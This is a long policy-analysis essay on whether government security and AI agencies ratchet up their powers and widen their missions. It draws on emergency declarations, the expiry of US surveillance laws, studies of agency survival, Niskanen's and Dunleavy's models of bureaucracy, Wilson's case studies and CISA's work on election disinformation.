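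The reply also makes the theory hard to refute with spending figures. Testing it requires a measure of power. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of the Covid pandemic, takes a step toward such a measure by counting regulatory restrictions in each American state between 2018 and 2020. But the count stops in the pandemic's first year, so it can capture the expansion but not the retrenchment, where a ratchet would appear. The best records spanning decades are declarations of emergency and laws with expiry dates.

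### Forty-seven emergencies

In 1976, Congress set up something close to a natural test of the ratchet effect. Little recounts for History.com that a Senate committee had found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, one declared by President Roosevelt in 1933, one by President Truman and two by President Nixon. The National Emergencies Act ended all four and required later ones to be renewed each year.

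Presidents have renewed many national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those 47 were at least ten years old. Another 34 had ended. For the remaining ten, the list records neither a termination nor a recent renewal, so totals of current emergencies vary slightly between sources. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, for example, gives 48 in its title.

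After several of the 34 endings, presidents declared new emergencies for the same purpose or country. President Reagan declared an emergency in 1983 to keep export controls running, and he and his successors declared five more for the same purpose by 2001, because the statute behind the controls kept expiring. Congress passed a permanent export-control law in 2018, but President Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025 because a few remaining provisions of the old law still depend on it. Presidents also lifted the emergencies concerning Nicaragua in 1990, Libya in 2004 and Burma in 2016, and later declared new ones for all three countries.

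Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the one for Covid, by a joint resolution in April 2023. That weakens Bate's argument, because he cited the pandemic as proof that emergency measures last. Higgs would probably reply that ending one emergency out of 91 is a poor record.

The total still overstates how much of the country lives under emergency rule, because most of these declarations support economic sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only a handful before 2019 that had any other purpose, and thinks presidents rarely abused the power in those years. The emergency about North Korea has been in force since 2008, but North Korea still has its nuclear programme, so the emergency's duration is not evidence of a ratchet.

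The emergencies that outlast their use are more telling. In 2014, President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraq's development fund but left the emergency itself in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. Trump also declared an emergency over the trade deficit in April 2025 to justify tariffs. He ended certain tariff actions in February 2026 but renewed the emergency the next month. A president needs to issue only one short notice a year to keep an emergency in force, and doing so preserves the option of using it again.

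### Surveillance laws with an expiry date

A government power is harder to renew when renewal requires a vote. Two surveillance powers that grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001 were both set to expire unless Congress extended them, and their histories differ.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain a secret court order for almost any business records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The National Security Agency used it for years to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress kept renewing the section until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the bulk collection in 2013. In 2015 Congress banned that practice but kept the rest of the power. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and section 215 lapsed. The FBI went back to the much narrower law in force before the Patriot Act, which covers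 the records of businesses such as hotels and car-rental firms. It could still use the wider power in investigations that had begun before the lapse. When Congress next renewed other surveillance powers in 2024, it did not revive section 215.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the larger programme. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, which inevitably include messages from Americans who write to them. President Bush had started a secret programme of this kind without court approval. Congress authorised the practice by statute in 2008 and renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

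Section 702 could have served as a model case for the ratchet theory until 12 June 2026, when it expired too. Members of both parties had voted down a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Some wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, also blames a months-long fight over the future of the country's top intelligence office.

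But collection hasn't stopped. A special court approves it for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term even if the statute expires first. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that companies would still have to comply. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes this as an attempt to restore the law before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over. By early December no one had settled whether the bill would include it.

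The obvious explanation for why section 215 lapsed and section 702 survived is that officials found section 702 more useful. The National Security Agency had shut down what remained of its phone-records programme in 2019, a year before section 215 lapsed, while the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. This record is consistent with a ratchet, in which agencies fight for whatever serves them, but also with a more sympathetic account in which Congress kept the useful power and dropped the other.

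The record does rule out the strong claim that security powers never recede, and not every retreat needed an expiry date. FBI searches for Americans' information in section 702 data, the most disputed part of that power, fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 while the law remained fully in force. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third that the official report calls slight. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's stricter approval procedures into the statute, but the power to collect messages stayed about as wide as before.

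Expiry dates evidently have some effect, but a slow and rather clumsy one. Section 215 lasted more than 18 years and section 702 almost 18. Both lapsed because Congress was deadlocked, not because officials announced that the danger had passed. An expiry date gives opponents of a power a real advantage, because they can end it by blocking a bill instead of having to pass one. It also means that a useful power can disappear because of a quarrel about something else.

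### Do agencies die?

People who expect a new agency to last forever often rely, knowingly or not, on a study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) identified 175 organisations that existed within the American executive branch in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. Over the same fifty years, the total number of organisations grew to 394.

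David Lewis reached a very different number in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He found that 62 percent of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period, and he identified political turnover as one of the main causes.

The answers differ largely because Kaufman compared lists from only two years, 1923 and 1973. He missed agencies that opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1943. The organisations on his 1923 list had also already survived their early years, and some were more than a century old. Both problems make agencies seem longer-lived than they are. Lewis counted agencies from their creation, so he included those that soon closed.

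The definition of death matters too. Kaufman counted an organisation as alive even if it had changed its name, its department or much of its work, so long as it kept a continuous identity. Someone who counts mergers or thorough reorganisations as deaths will find many more deaths.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the figures are. If Kaufman's organisations faced the same risk every year, that risk was about a third of 1 percent, and 97 in 100 would survive any given decade. If agencies in Lewis's period were created at a steady pace and also faced a constant risk, that risk would have to be nearly 5 percent a year to produce his result. Only about 62 in 100 would then last 10 years, and half would be gone within 15. Real risks aren't constant, but no reasonable adjustment would make the two figures match.

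Neither study is a good test of Higgs's argument, because both counts mostly miss the agencies of the world wars, which are his clearest examples and the largest group of emergency agencies in American history. Governments had closed most of the First World War agencies before Kaufman's first snapshot, the Second World War agencies were created and abolished between his two snapshots, and Lewis's data start in 1946. Including these agencies would make agencies look shorter-lived, since governments abolished most of them.

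### The odds for a new agency

Lewis's figure is the better starting point for estimating how long an AI agency created next year would last, because it describes new agencies, while Kaufman's describes established ones. It suggests a roughly 40% chance that the agency would be gone within a decade, with the risk highest when its political opponents take office. If the agency survived for thirty years, Kaufman's figure would become more relevant.

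Closing an agency does not always end its powers. By the time Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the start of 1985, the federal government had given up control of domestic air fares and routes, but the board's other duties passed to the Department of Transportation. Ten years later, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave what was left of its railroad regulation to a new board. Anyone who fears the power to block AI models has reason to ask what would happen to that power if the agency closed, since a different department could inherit it without the agency's expertise.

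The record on renewals is more useful for judging emergency powers. A power that one official can renew alone will probably last a long time, as with the emergencies that presidents extend every year. If the legislature must vote to renew it, the power may still last for many years, but opponents get repeated chances to end it and sometimes do. An AI agency could operate under either rule, so there is no single base rate for how long its emergency powers would last.

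The spending studies help least, because a ratchet of 2 percent of GDP, accumulated over many business cycles and across whole governments, is almost no evidence of whether one small agency will keep its staff after a scare about AI. None of these numbers show whether what lasted deserved to. Kaufman's 148 surviving organizations presumably include some that were doing necessary work in 1973 and some that weren't.

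Kaufman's and Lewis's figures provide no base rate for mission creep, because an agency that kept to its original task for fifty years and one that took on a dozen new subjects each count as one survivor.

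## Do officials seek bigger budgets and wider missions?

Since there is no base rate for mission creep, critics of a new agency need a theory of why agencies grow. Most assume that officials benefit when their agency grows. The economist William Niskanen turned this assumption into a model with definite predictions, which he set out in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) listed what the head of a bureau might care about: salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the bureau is to run and to change. He argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so an economist can treat the official as trying to maximize the budget. He thought this assumption would work even for officials who care more about the public interest than about money. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants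 of recent years had greatly enlarged their bureaus' budgets.

### The model, step by step

A company sells its product by the unit. A bureau promises its sponsor (the legislature or minister that funds it) a whole year's output in return for a whole year's budget. Suppose a bureau tests AI models, and let Q be the number of tests it runs in a year. The most that the sponsor would pay for Q tests is

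B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

The first test is worth about *a* to the sponsor, and each extra test is worth a little less than the one before. The least that the bureau could spend on Q tests is

C(Q) = cQ + dQ²

so each extra test costs a little more, perhaps because the bureau has to hire people who are harder to find.

The efficient number of tests makes the gap between value and cost, (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q², as large as possible. At that point one more test would add as much to cost as to value, so a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives

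Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d))

But the head of the bureau wants the largest budget, and the sponsor's willingness to pay keeps rising past the efficient point. So the bureau adds tests until its budget only just covers its costs. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² and dividing by Q gives

Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is twice the efficient number. The bureau stops sooner only if it first reaches Q = a/(2b), the point beyond which extra tests would reduce the total the sponsor is willing to pay.

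If *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 20 and *d* = 1, with money in thousands of dollars, the efficient number of tests is 20. They are worth 1,600 and cost 800, leaving a surplus of 800. The bureau runs 40 tests, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400, so it gets a budget of 2,400 and the surplus disappears. (Demand wouldn't run out until 50 tests.) The fortieth test costs 99 and is worth 21. An auditor looking for idle staff wouldn't find any, because the whole budget goes on testing, but some of those tests cost more than they are worth.

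If testing is cheaper, with *d* at 0.2, the budget could cover 66 tests, but the sponsor wants no more than 50. The bureau then runs 50 tests on a budget of 2,500, although it could run them for 1,500. Niskanen called the difference "fat". He pointed out that the bureau has no incentive to reveal its minimum costs, or even to find out what they are.

In the model, the head of a bureau also has a reason to promote demand for its services. Suppose a scare raises *a* from 100 to 140 in the first example. The efficient number of tests rises from 20 to 30, and their cost from 800 to 1,500. The bureau goes from 40 tests to 60, and its budget doubles to 4,800. Niskanen expected bureaus to put considerable effort into promotion, citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the government must supposedly meet at any cost. Their suppliers would help, since they also profit from the extra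 output.

### Why the sponsor puts up with it

The sponsor in the first example would much rather have 20 tests for 800 than 40 tests for 2,400. The bureau gets its way because only it knows what a smaller programme would cost, and because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, an idea Niskanen credits to the economist Gordon Tullock. According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau finds the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. If the legislature believes that 20 tests would cost nearly 1,600, it has little reason to ask for 20.

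Both assumptions can fail. If an audit reveals the true costs, the legislature can insist on 20 tests for 800, so the audit is worth up to 800 to it. The legislature may also be able to bargain. If it and the bureau met halfway, they might settle on 30 tests for 1,500, which the legislature values at 2,100. The bureau would still run 10 more tests than it should, but the legislature would keep a surplus of 600. In 1983 the political scientists Miller and Moe argued that once the legislature bargains, a budget-maximizing bureau would not necessarily produce too much.

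Some sponsors don't want to check for waste. *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), a textbook chapter on the model, notes that most members of the US House agriculture committee are likely to come from farming districts. The legislators best placed to spot waste in the agriculture department therefore represent voters who benefit from it.

Niskanen's favourite remedy was competition, with legislatures creating rival bureaus and encouraging existing ones to take over each other's work. This is close to recommending mission creep, which complicates citing him against it. He expected the reformed bureaucracy to contain many bureaus whose various products had no obvious relation to one another, and he accepted this because he thought monopoly was the bigger problem.

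### Slack, status and interesting work

Niskanen later changed his mind about what officials maximize. His former student Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recalls that Niskanen was troubled by the model's most common case, in which a bureau produces too much but with perfect efficiency. In 1975 Niskanen revised the model, drawing on a 1974 critique by the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger. Officials in the new version also care about the discretionary budget, meaning the money left over once the bureau has covered its minimum costs. Civil service rules forbid them from taking a share of this surplus as pay, as a company manager can, so they take it as perks, including the comfort of not having to keep all their staff fully occupied.

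In the example, the bureau has no slack at 40 tests and the most slack at 20. The sponsor would pay 1,600 for those 20 tests, which cost 800. A bureau that cared only about slack would run 20 tests, the efficient number, and waste 800 on itself. One that cared about both slack and output might run 30 tests on a budget of 2,100 and waste 600. The revised model predicts a smaller bureau with more slack. It is harder to test, because it could fit both a large agency with little slack and a small one with a lot.

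By 1991 Niskanen had also accepted that some officials are zealots for whatever their bureau produces. He said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. According to Weimer, he gave up his job as Ford's chief economist rather than prepare analyses supporting import quotas on cars, which someone who mainly wanted to maximize his income would not have done.

According to Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to refute the public choice account of bureaucracy but ended up producing one of his own. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, Dunleavy (1985) criticized earlier writers for being vague about what officials want and for assuming that every agency is a simple hierarchy. In his own theory, no single person controls a bureau, so a bigger budget is a collective good that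 each official would prefer someone else to fight for.

Each official weighs the time and effort of lobbying against the benefit of a bigger budget, multiplied by the chance that their lobbying will make the difference. If a larger budget would be worth $5,000 to a deputy director, and her lobbying would make it 5 percentage points more likely, her expected gain is $250, which may not justify a month of meetings. Junior staff would gain the most from expansion but have the least influence over it.

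Dunleavy also separated kinds of budget that Niskanen had treated as one. The core budget pays for the agency's own operations, while the programme budget also includes money it passes on to others. An official who distributes $10 billion in pensions doesn't gain much from distributing $11 billion. Dunleavy therefore expects agencies to seek bigger budgets mainly when they spend most of the money on themselves, as tax collectors and regulators do. Otherwise he expects "bureau-shaping", in which senior officials try to turn their agency into a small elite unit close to power and hand the routine work to others.

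Some figures that Dunleavy cites fit this quite well. Between 1959 and 1978, the share of American federal employees in the bottom four of eighteen grades fell from 40 to 21 percent, and the share in the top five rose from 6.5 to 14 percent, while total employment grew only from 2.24 million to 2.48 million. But better office machines probably eliminated some of the lowest jobs anyway, so the figures don't show that senior officials planned the change.

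From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine work into separate bodies called Next Steps agencies, much as bureau-shaping would predict. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the theory more directly by interviewing 77 current and former senior officials from four departments, many of whom had been there before and after the change. They concluded that politicians had been the main force behind the reform. Some of the officials enjoyed management, and senior officials ended up doing more of it than before. Of the 77, 51 had retired, and people don't always remember their motives accurately. Still, the theory was wrong about who wanted the reform and how it changed senior officials' work.

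### Tests of budget maximization

*Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) presented the first direct tests of Niskanen's model. In the model, a bureau whose costs fall expands enough to raise its total spending. In the first example, if the cost parameter *c* falls from 20 to 10, the bureau runs 45 tests instead of 40 and its budget rises from 2,400 to 2,475. Existing research on the demand for public services didn't show this pattern. The evidence didn't support a second prediction, about the demand for public employees, either.

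Other researchers compared public and private producers of the same service. Dollery and Hamburger report that a 1977 survey by Spann found the public producers less efficient in most activities. Millward reviewed the same studies in 1982 and found that competition explained the differences better than ownership did. This supports Niskanen's dislike of monopoly more than his account of officials' motives. His central claim, that bureaus produce too much, is much harder to check because nobody can observe what the sponsor would be willing to pay for each level of output.

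*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) brought together two decades of research on this question, and Weimer calls the record mixed. A rising budget is weak evidence that officials sought it, because voters who want more of a service will get a bigger bureau even if its head has no ambition. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a chapter in that volume, Kiewiet recalls that many early observers attributed the growth of the public sector to rising affluence and a desire for social progress.

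In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat*, Dolan (2002) used survey research from 1996 and 1997 to compare the American public's views on 15 programmes with those of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career officials. The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid, according to Government Executive (2002). About 47 percent of the public wanted more money for Social Security, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

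The executives did not favour their own departments either. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to spend less than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and they thought public schools deserved an increase more than those programmes did. Dolan acknowledged that the executives knew more than the public about what the government already spent. She also doubted that people's answers about particular programmes show what they really want the government to spend.

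Dolan's survey is good evidence against the claim that officials want more of everything, but weaker evidence about the budgets they have most reason to care about. Dolan asked about programmes, and on Dunleavy's account an executive who sees no need for higher pensions may still want fifty more staff to administer the present ones. Giving an opinion in a survey also has no consequences for the executive. A stricter test would look at what the same executives requested for their own budgets.

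Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, reviews the development of such theories and finds that the early ones assumed a badly uninformed legislature and predicted opposite extremes. Officials who maximized their budgets would supply too much, while those who sought favours would supply too little, because a scarce permit is more valuable to the official who grants it.

Overall, the evidence suggests that some officials want bigger budgets, and that whether they do depends on the agency and how closely somebody is watching. This is enough evidence to take the worry seriously, but not enough to predict how fast a particular agency will grow.

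### More money and more subjects

In Niskanen's model, Q counts units of a single product. A bureau that goes from 20 tests to 40 has grown without widening its scope. Niskanen mostly left bureaus with several products for later work, but a simple extension of the example shows when a budget maximizer would look for a new subject.

In the version with cheap testing, the bureau already runs all 50 tests that the sponsor wants, so further tests won't raise its budget. It also has 1,000 of fat. Suppose the sponsor would pay 900 for a set of reports on AI and employment that cost 1,500 to write. A new bureau set up to write them couldn't cover its costs. But the testing bureau can cover the missing 600 from its fat, and its total budget rises from 2,500 to 3,400. In the version with expensive testing, the bureau has no spare money and can take on only tasks whose funding covers their cost. If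 officials do maximize budgets, mission creep should be most common in agencies that have met all the demand for their original service and have money to spare.

James Q. Wilson, a conservative political scientist, rejected the idea that officials seek bigger budgets and wider missions. He argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies value autonomy, the freedom to do their own job in their own way, and often turn down tasks that threaten it. The policy consultant who writes as davekasten retells several of Wilson's cases. The FBI didn't want money for narcotics work because agents can't "solve" drug trafficking the way they can solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon.

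The Social Security Administration is Wilson's most detailed example. Its staff were proud of getting pension cheques out on time, and they cheered when the agency opened on nights and weekends to serve pensioners better. Then Congress put the agency in charge of disability benefits. The staff had to decide who was disabled, which meant arguing with applicants. They hated this work, they missed deadlines, and morale collapsed.

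Niskanen replied to Wilson in the magazine Reason with *Getting Down to Details*, objecting that Wilson "offers almost as many explanations as facts". He also said that Wilson had misunderstood the purpose of economic theories of bureaucracy, which is to explain the general relation between governments and bureaus, not the behaviour of a particular bureau. Economics doesn't predict the fortunes of single companies either. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it is awkward for critics of an AI agency, who want to forecast what one particular bureau will do. Niskanen agreed with Wilson that this takes a lot of information about the bureau.

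Wilson's cases are only partly reassuring, because an agency's mission can widen even when its officials don't want it to. The Social Security Administration got disability benefits, the FBI reluctantly joined the drug war, and the Agriculture Department still runs food stamps.

### How other people widen a mission

Legislators often have a stronger reason than officials to add tasks. When a new problem comes up, an existing agency has staff, offices and a line in the budget, while creating a new agency takes a political fight. The Cato Institute's *Niskanen Discriminatory Democracy* traces the pressure for bigger budgets to the creation and continued existence of a designated agency. That pressure can come from outside the agency as well as inside, since people who want something done know which agency to ask.

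davekasten draws a conclusion that the critics won't like. If existing agencies fight unfamiliar work, then the government may need new agencies for new dangers, and he includes "possible future threats from superintelligent computer programs" among them. If Congress refuses to create an AI agency but still wants something done, it will give the job to a department that was set up for something else. That department would then have undergone mission creep.

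A vague mandate lets officials widen their work without asking anyone, by deciding that a word such as "safety" covers a new subject, and it may take a lawsuit to stop them. But vagueness can also narrow an agency's work, because the staff have to decide for themselves what the job is. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, are supposed to look for dangers to health as well as safety. Wilson found that they concentrated on minor safety violations, which are easy to write up, and neglected health hazards that were more serious but harder to measure.

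An organisation can also run out of work because it has succeeded. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* quotes its purpose as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. It recruited thousands of volunteers, raised money through its March of Dimes campaigns, and paid for much of the research behind the 1955 vaccine. The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers in a 1957 book. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts that the foundation eventually had to decide what to do with their energy and devotion once the job was done. In 1958 it announced it would take on arthritis and birth defects. It later concentrated on birth defects and premature births, and it still exists.

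The foundation was a charity, so its donors and volunteers could have left when its purpose changed. Enough of them stayed to keep it going, which suggests that they approved. Taxpayers can't withdraw their support in the same way, but a government agency usually needs permission from a minister or legislature before making such a large change. The polio case shows that an organisation can outlive its original purpose with the consent of the people who pay for it, and without anyone behaving badly.

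### What the theories predict for an AI institute

A hypothetical institute employs 200 people, most of them researchers, who test frontier models by agreement with the developers. It gets its funding from a government department and can't compel anyone to do anything.

Niskanen's conditions partly hold. Few ministers could judge whether it takes three people or thirty to find out if a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the institute has an information advantage. It also gains from public alarm, and one might expect its most worrying announcements to come shortly before budget decisions. But companies and private evaluators run similar tests, so the department can compare prices. Niskanen also expected new bureaus to watch their costs, because they haven't yet exhausted their sponsor's demand. As long as more capable models keep arriving, there will be more testing to do.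 His theory therefore predicts that the institute will grow quickly and stick to its subject, at least in its early years.

Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory also predicts budget-seeking here, because the institute spends nearly all its money on its own staff and computers. Budget growth therefore can't show whether his theory or Niskanen's is right, but the two differ on which work a director would keep. Dunleavy's director would pass the routine tests to contractors and keep the research and the meetings with ministers, whereas Niskanen's would keep everything that brings in money.

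If the institute has money to spare, civil service rules will probably stop it from matching AI companies' salaries. It could instead use the money to give researchers more computing time and more freedom to choose their own projects. Some would then study subjects outside the mandate because they found them interesting. This would be a mild form of mission creep, and easy to miss because the budget might not change.

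Wilson's account implies that the staff would care a lot about which tasks they got. They would probably welcome testing how well models can hack into computer networks, because this uses skills they already have and gives fairly clear results. They would be much less keen to judge whether a chatbot is politically biased, because no test would settle the question and half the legislature would be angry with them whatever they found. Like the workplace inspectors, researchers with a vague mandate might also concentrate on whatever they can measure and neglect the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is much harder to test for and is part of the reason for having an institute.

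AI safety institutes are unlikely to achieve their original goal soon and need a new one, as the polio foundation did after the vaccine, because nobody has solved the problem of dangerous AI. Politicians seem much more likely to widen an institute's mission by assigning it new tasks. A minister who wants something done about chatbots and children will think first of the body with "AI" in its name. If the new task comes without new money, the institute's scope widens but its staff doesn't grow, so fewer people are left to do the original tests.

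Officials at a licensing agency, by contrast, might gain more from approving few models than from running many tests, because companies would work hard to win their favour. Dollery and Hamburger note that regulators can push much of the cost of their work onto the people they regulate, so the agency, like the military draft in Higgs's account, could also cost far more than its budget showed.

Most of these theories are consistent with a wider mission for the institute, so a longer list of subjects wouldn't show which of them was right. Knowing who asked for each addition would help. If the institute's own budget request included a plan to study political bias, that would support the view that officials seek wider missions. If a minister assigned the task by letter and the staff objected, Wilson would have been right about the staff even though the mission widened.

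## What happened to earlier security and safety agencies?

Records from two American agencies show who widened their missions and what reasons those people gave. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first protected power grids and voting machines, but within two years its staff were passing complaints about tweets to Twitter. The Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and Congress later told it to both promote and regulate nuclear power. CISA's history matters most to people worried about free speech. The commission is a closer comparison for existential AI risk, because nuclear weapons could kill a large part of humanity.

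### From voting machines to tweets

On 6 January 2017, two weeks before he left office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson added election infrastructure to the "critical infrastructure" that his department helps protect. The change covered polling places, storage sites, counting centres, voter registration databases and voting machines, but not what people say about elections. Johnson made it without a vote in Congress, and despite its limits it gave his department a reason to take an interest in elections generally.

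In March 2018, while Congress was still working on the bill that would create the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with disinformation about that year's midterms. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 16 November. CISA absorbed the task force soon after the agency opened. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Republican report, offers CISA as a warning about AI agencies. According to the report, the bill's supporters thought they were renaming and strengthening an existing cybersecurity office. That office's budget request for 2019 included no work on disinformation.

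The work on speech began eight months before CISA existed. The agency inherited this work, which Congress hadn't discussed when it wrote the mandate, and its officials then expanded it. The task force, the first regular meetings with social media companies and the forwarding of posts in 2020 all date from Trump's first term, although the Biden administration gets the blame in the report's subtitle.

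Officials on the task force told the committee that they didn't separate foreign posts from domestic ones, despite the task force's name. By 2020 this meant they were mostly looking at posts by Americans. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory and worked with CISA, said in November 2020 that "almost all" of the false material about the election was domestic. In January 2021 the task force dropped "foreign" from its name and became the Mis-, Dis- and Malinformation team. CISA defined malinformation as factual information used out of context to mislead or harm, so the team now covered some true statements.

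CISA called forwarding posts "switchboarding". A state or local official who saw a false claim about voting would send it to CISA, which would pass it to the platform. In one exchange, an official at Maryland's elections board emailed some tweets about postal ballots to Brian Scully, who led the team. Scully forwarded them to Twitter, which replied immediately that it would escalate them and later confirmed that it had acted on them for breaking its rules. Scully testified that the companies decided what to do under their own policies. He also acknowledged that they wouldn't have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them.

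CISA also helped start a private effort, the Election Integrity Partnership, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington ran. The idea came from some of CISA's interns, Stanford students who noticed that most election offices had nobody to monitor social media. The partnership sent the platforms more than 600 reports in the two months before the 2020 election.

Officials had to explain how this protected infrastructure. Scully said in a 2023 deposition that false posts could threaten it in many ways, for instance through finances or reputations. An advisory council to the department argued that disinformation undermines confidence in the security of elections. Jen Easterly, CISA's director under President Biden, went furthest, saying that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure". When a lawyer asked Scully whether critical infrastructure included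 cognitive infrastructure, he answered, "not through national policy." The meaning of "infrastructure" had expanded from voting machines to public trust in them, and then to what people think, without any change in the statute.

The push to expand seems to have come more from local election officials and interns than from an ambitious director. The officials wanted somewhere to send their complaints, and the interns saw a gap and proposed a way to fill it. The department's inspector general, whose office is supposed to catch overreach, audited the disinformation work from 2021 to 2022 and recommended only that the department develop a unified strategy for it. When the Senate committee later asked the social media companies whether they had checked CISA's legal authority before working with it, none of those that replied had done so. The Election Integrity Partnership wrote in a 2021 report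 that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, but it had already worked with CISA through the 2020 election.

### Censorship or a forwarding service?

In June 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing CISA of colluding with technology companies and researchers to censor Americans. Two months later, in a letter to the homeland security secretary, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) alleged that Kim Wyman, a CISA adviser on elections, had admitted that the agency moved its switchboarding to an outside organisation it funded in order to evade a lawsuit. If that is right, the lawsuit made the work harder to see but did not stop it.

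Easterly responded that CISA "does not and has never censored speech", as quoted in ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute*. The Election Integrity Partnership replied that the companies had decided for themselves how to treat its reports, and that it had invited both the Republican and Democratic national committees to submit claims. Many posts stayed up after the partnership reported them, including some that spread a false rumour about felt-tip pens spoiling ballots. In a statement quoted by ADN America, the partnership also said it had sent no reports on CISA's behalf, and that lawyers in the first Trump administration had approved the relationship.

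Both sides agree that CISA met the companies regularly and forwarded posts by Americans, and that the companies removed or labelled some of them. They disagree about whether a company can treat a message from a security agency as an ordinary complaint. The committee's account of the Maryland exchange contains no threat, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply without one. Nobody has shown how many of the forwarded posts the platforms would have left alone if a private citizen had sent the same email.

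The courts didn't settle this either. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of officials, and a federal judge in Louisiana ordered many agencies to stop asking platforms to remove content. An appeals court narrowed the order to a few bodies that it thought had probably violated the First Amendment. According to KVIA, the court left CISA out of its first ruling but added it a few weeks later.

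The case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The justices threw out the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown an injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed government pressure for Twitter's restrictions on him. But his own declaration showed that Twitter had acted under its rule against posting private, intimate media without consent, and the Court found no evidence that his injuries were likely traceable to the FBI or CISA. The majority also thought that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement.

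The decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* is weak evidence for either side because the Court did not decide whether CISA had violated the First Amendment. It does show that a person who suspects an agency got a post removed will struggle to prove it. Justice Alito (2024), in dissent, took seriously the lower court's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". But his argument was mainly about White House pressure on Facebook over Covid, which a president's staff can apply whether or not an agency like CISA exists.

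The remaining parties in *Missouri v. Biden* settled in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars CISA and two health bodies, for ten years, from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress posts and from dictating their moderation decisions. Judge Terry Doughty approved the deal, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The parties agreed that, apart from what its text states explicitly, the settlement was not an admission about the facts or the law. Senator Eric Schmitt's office (2026) nevertheless announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech.

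The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts, and it lets officials keep giving the platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". Even for those posts, the decree would seem to allow what Scully described doing in 2020, which was forwarding a post and leaving the decision to the platform.

### How the work ended

CISA began scaling back its work on election rumours before any court forced it to. It had no contact with social media companies on Election Day in 2023, and it stopped using its website to correct rumours as they spread, according to Michigan Public (2024). By the following spring, it had resumed some communication with the companies.

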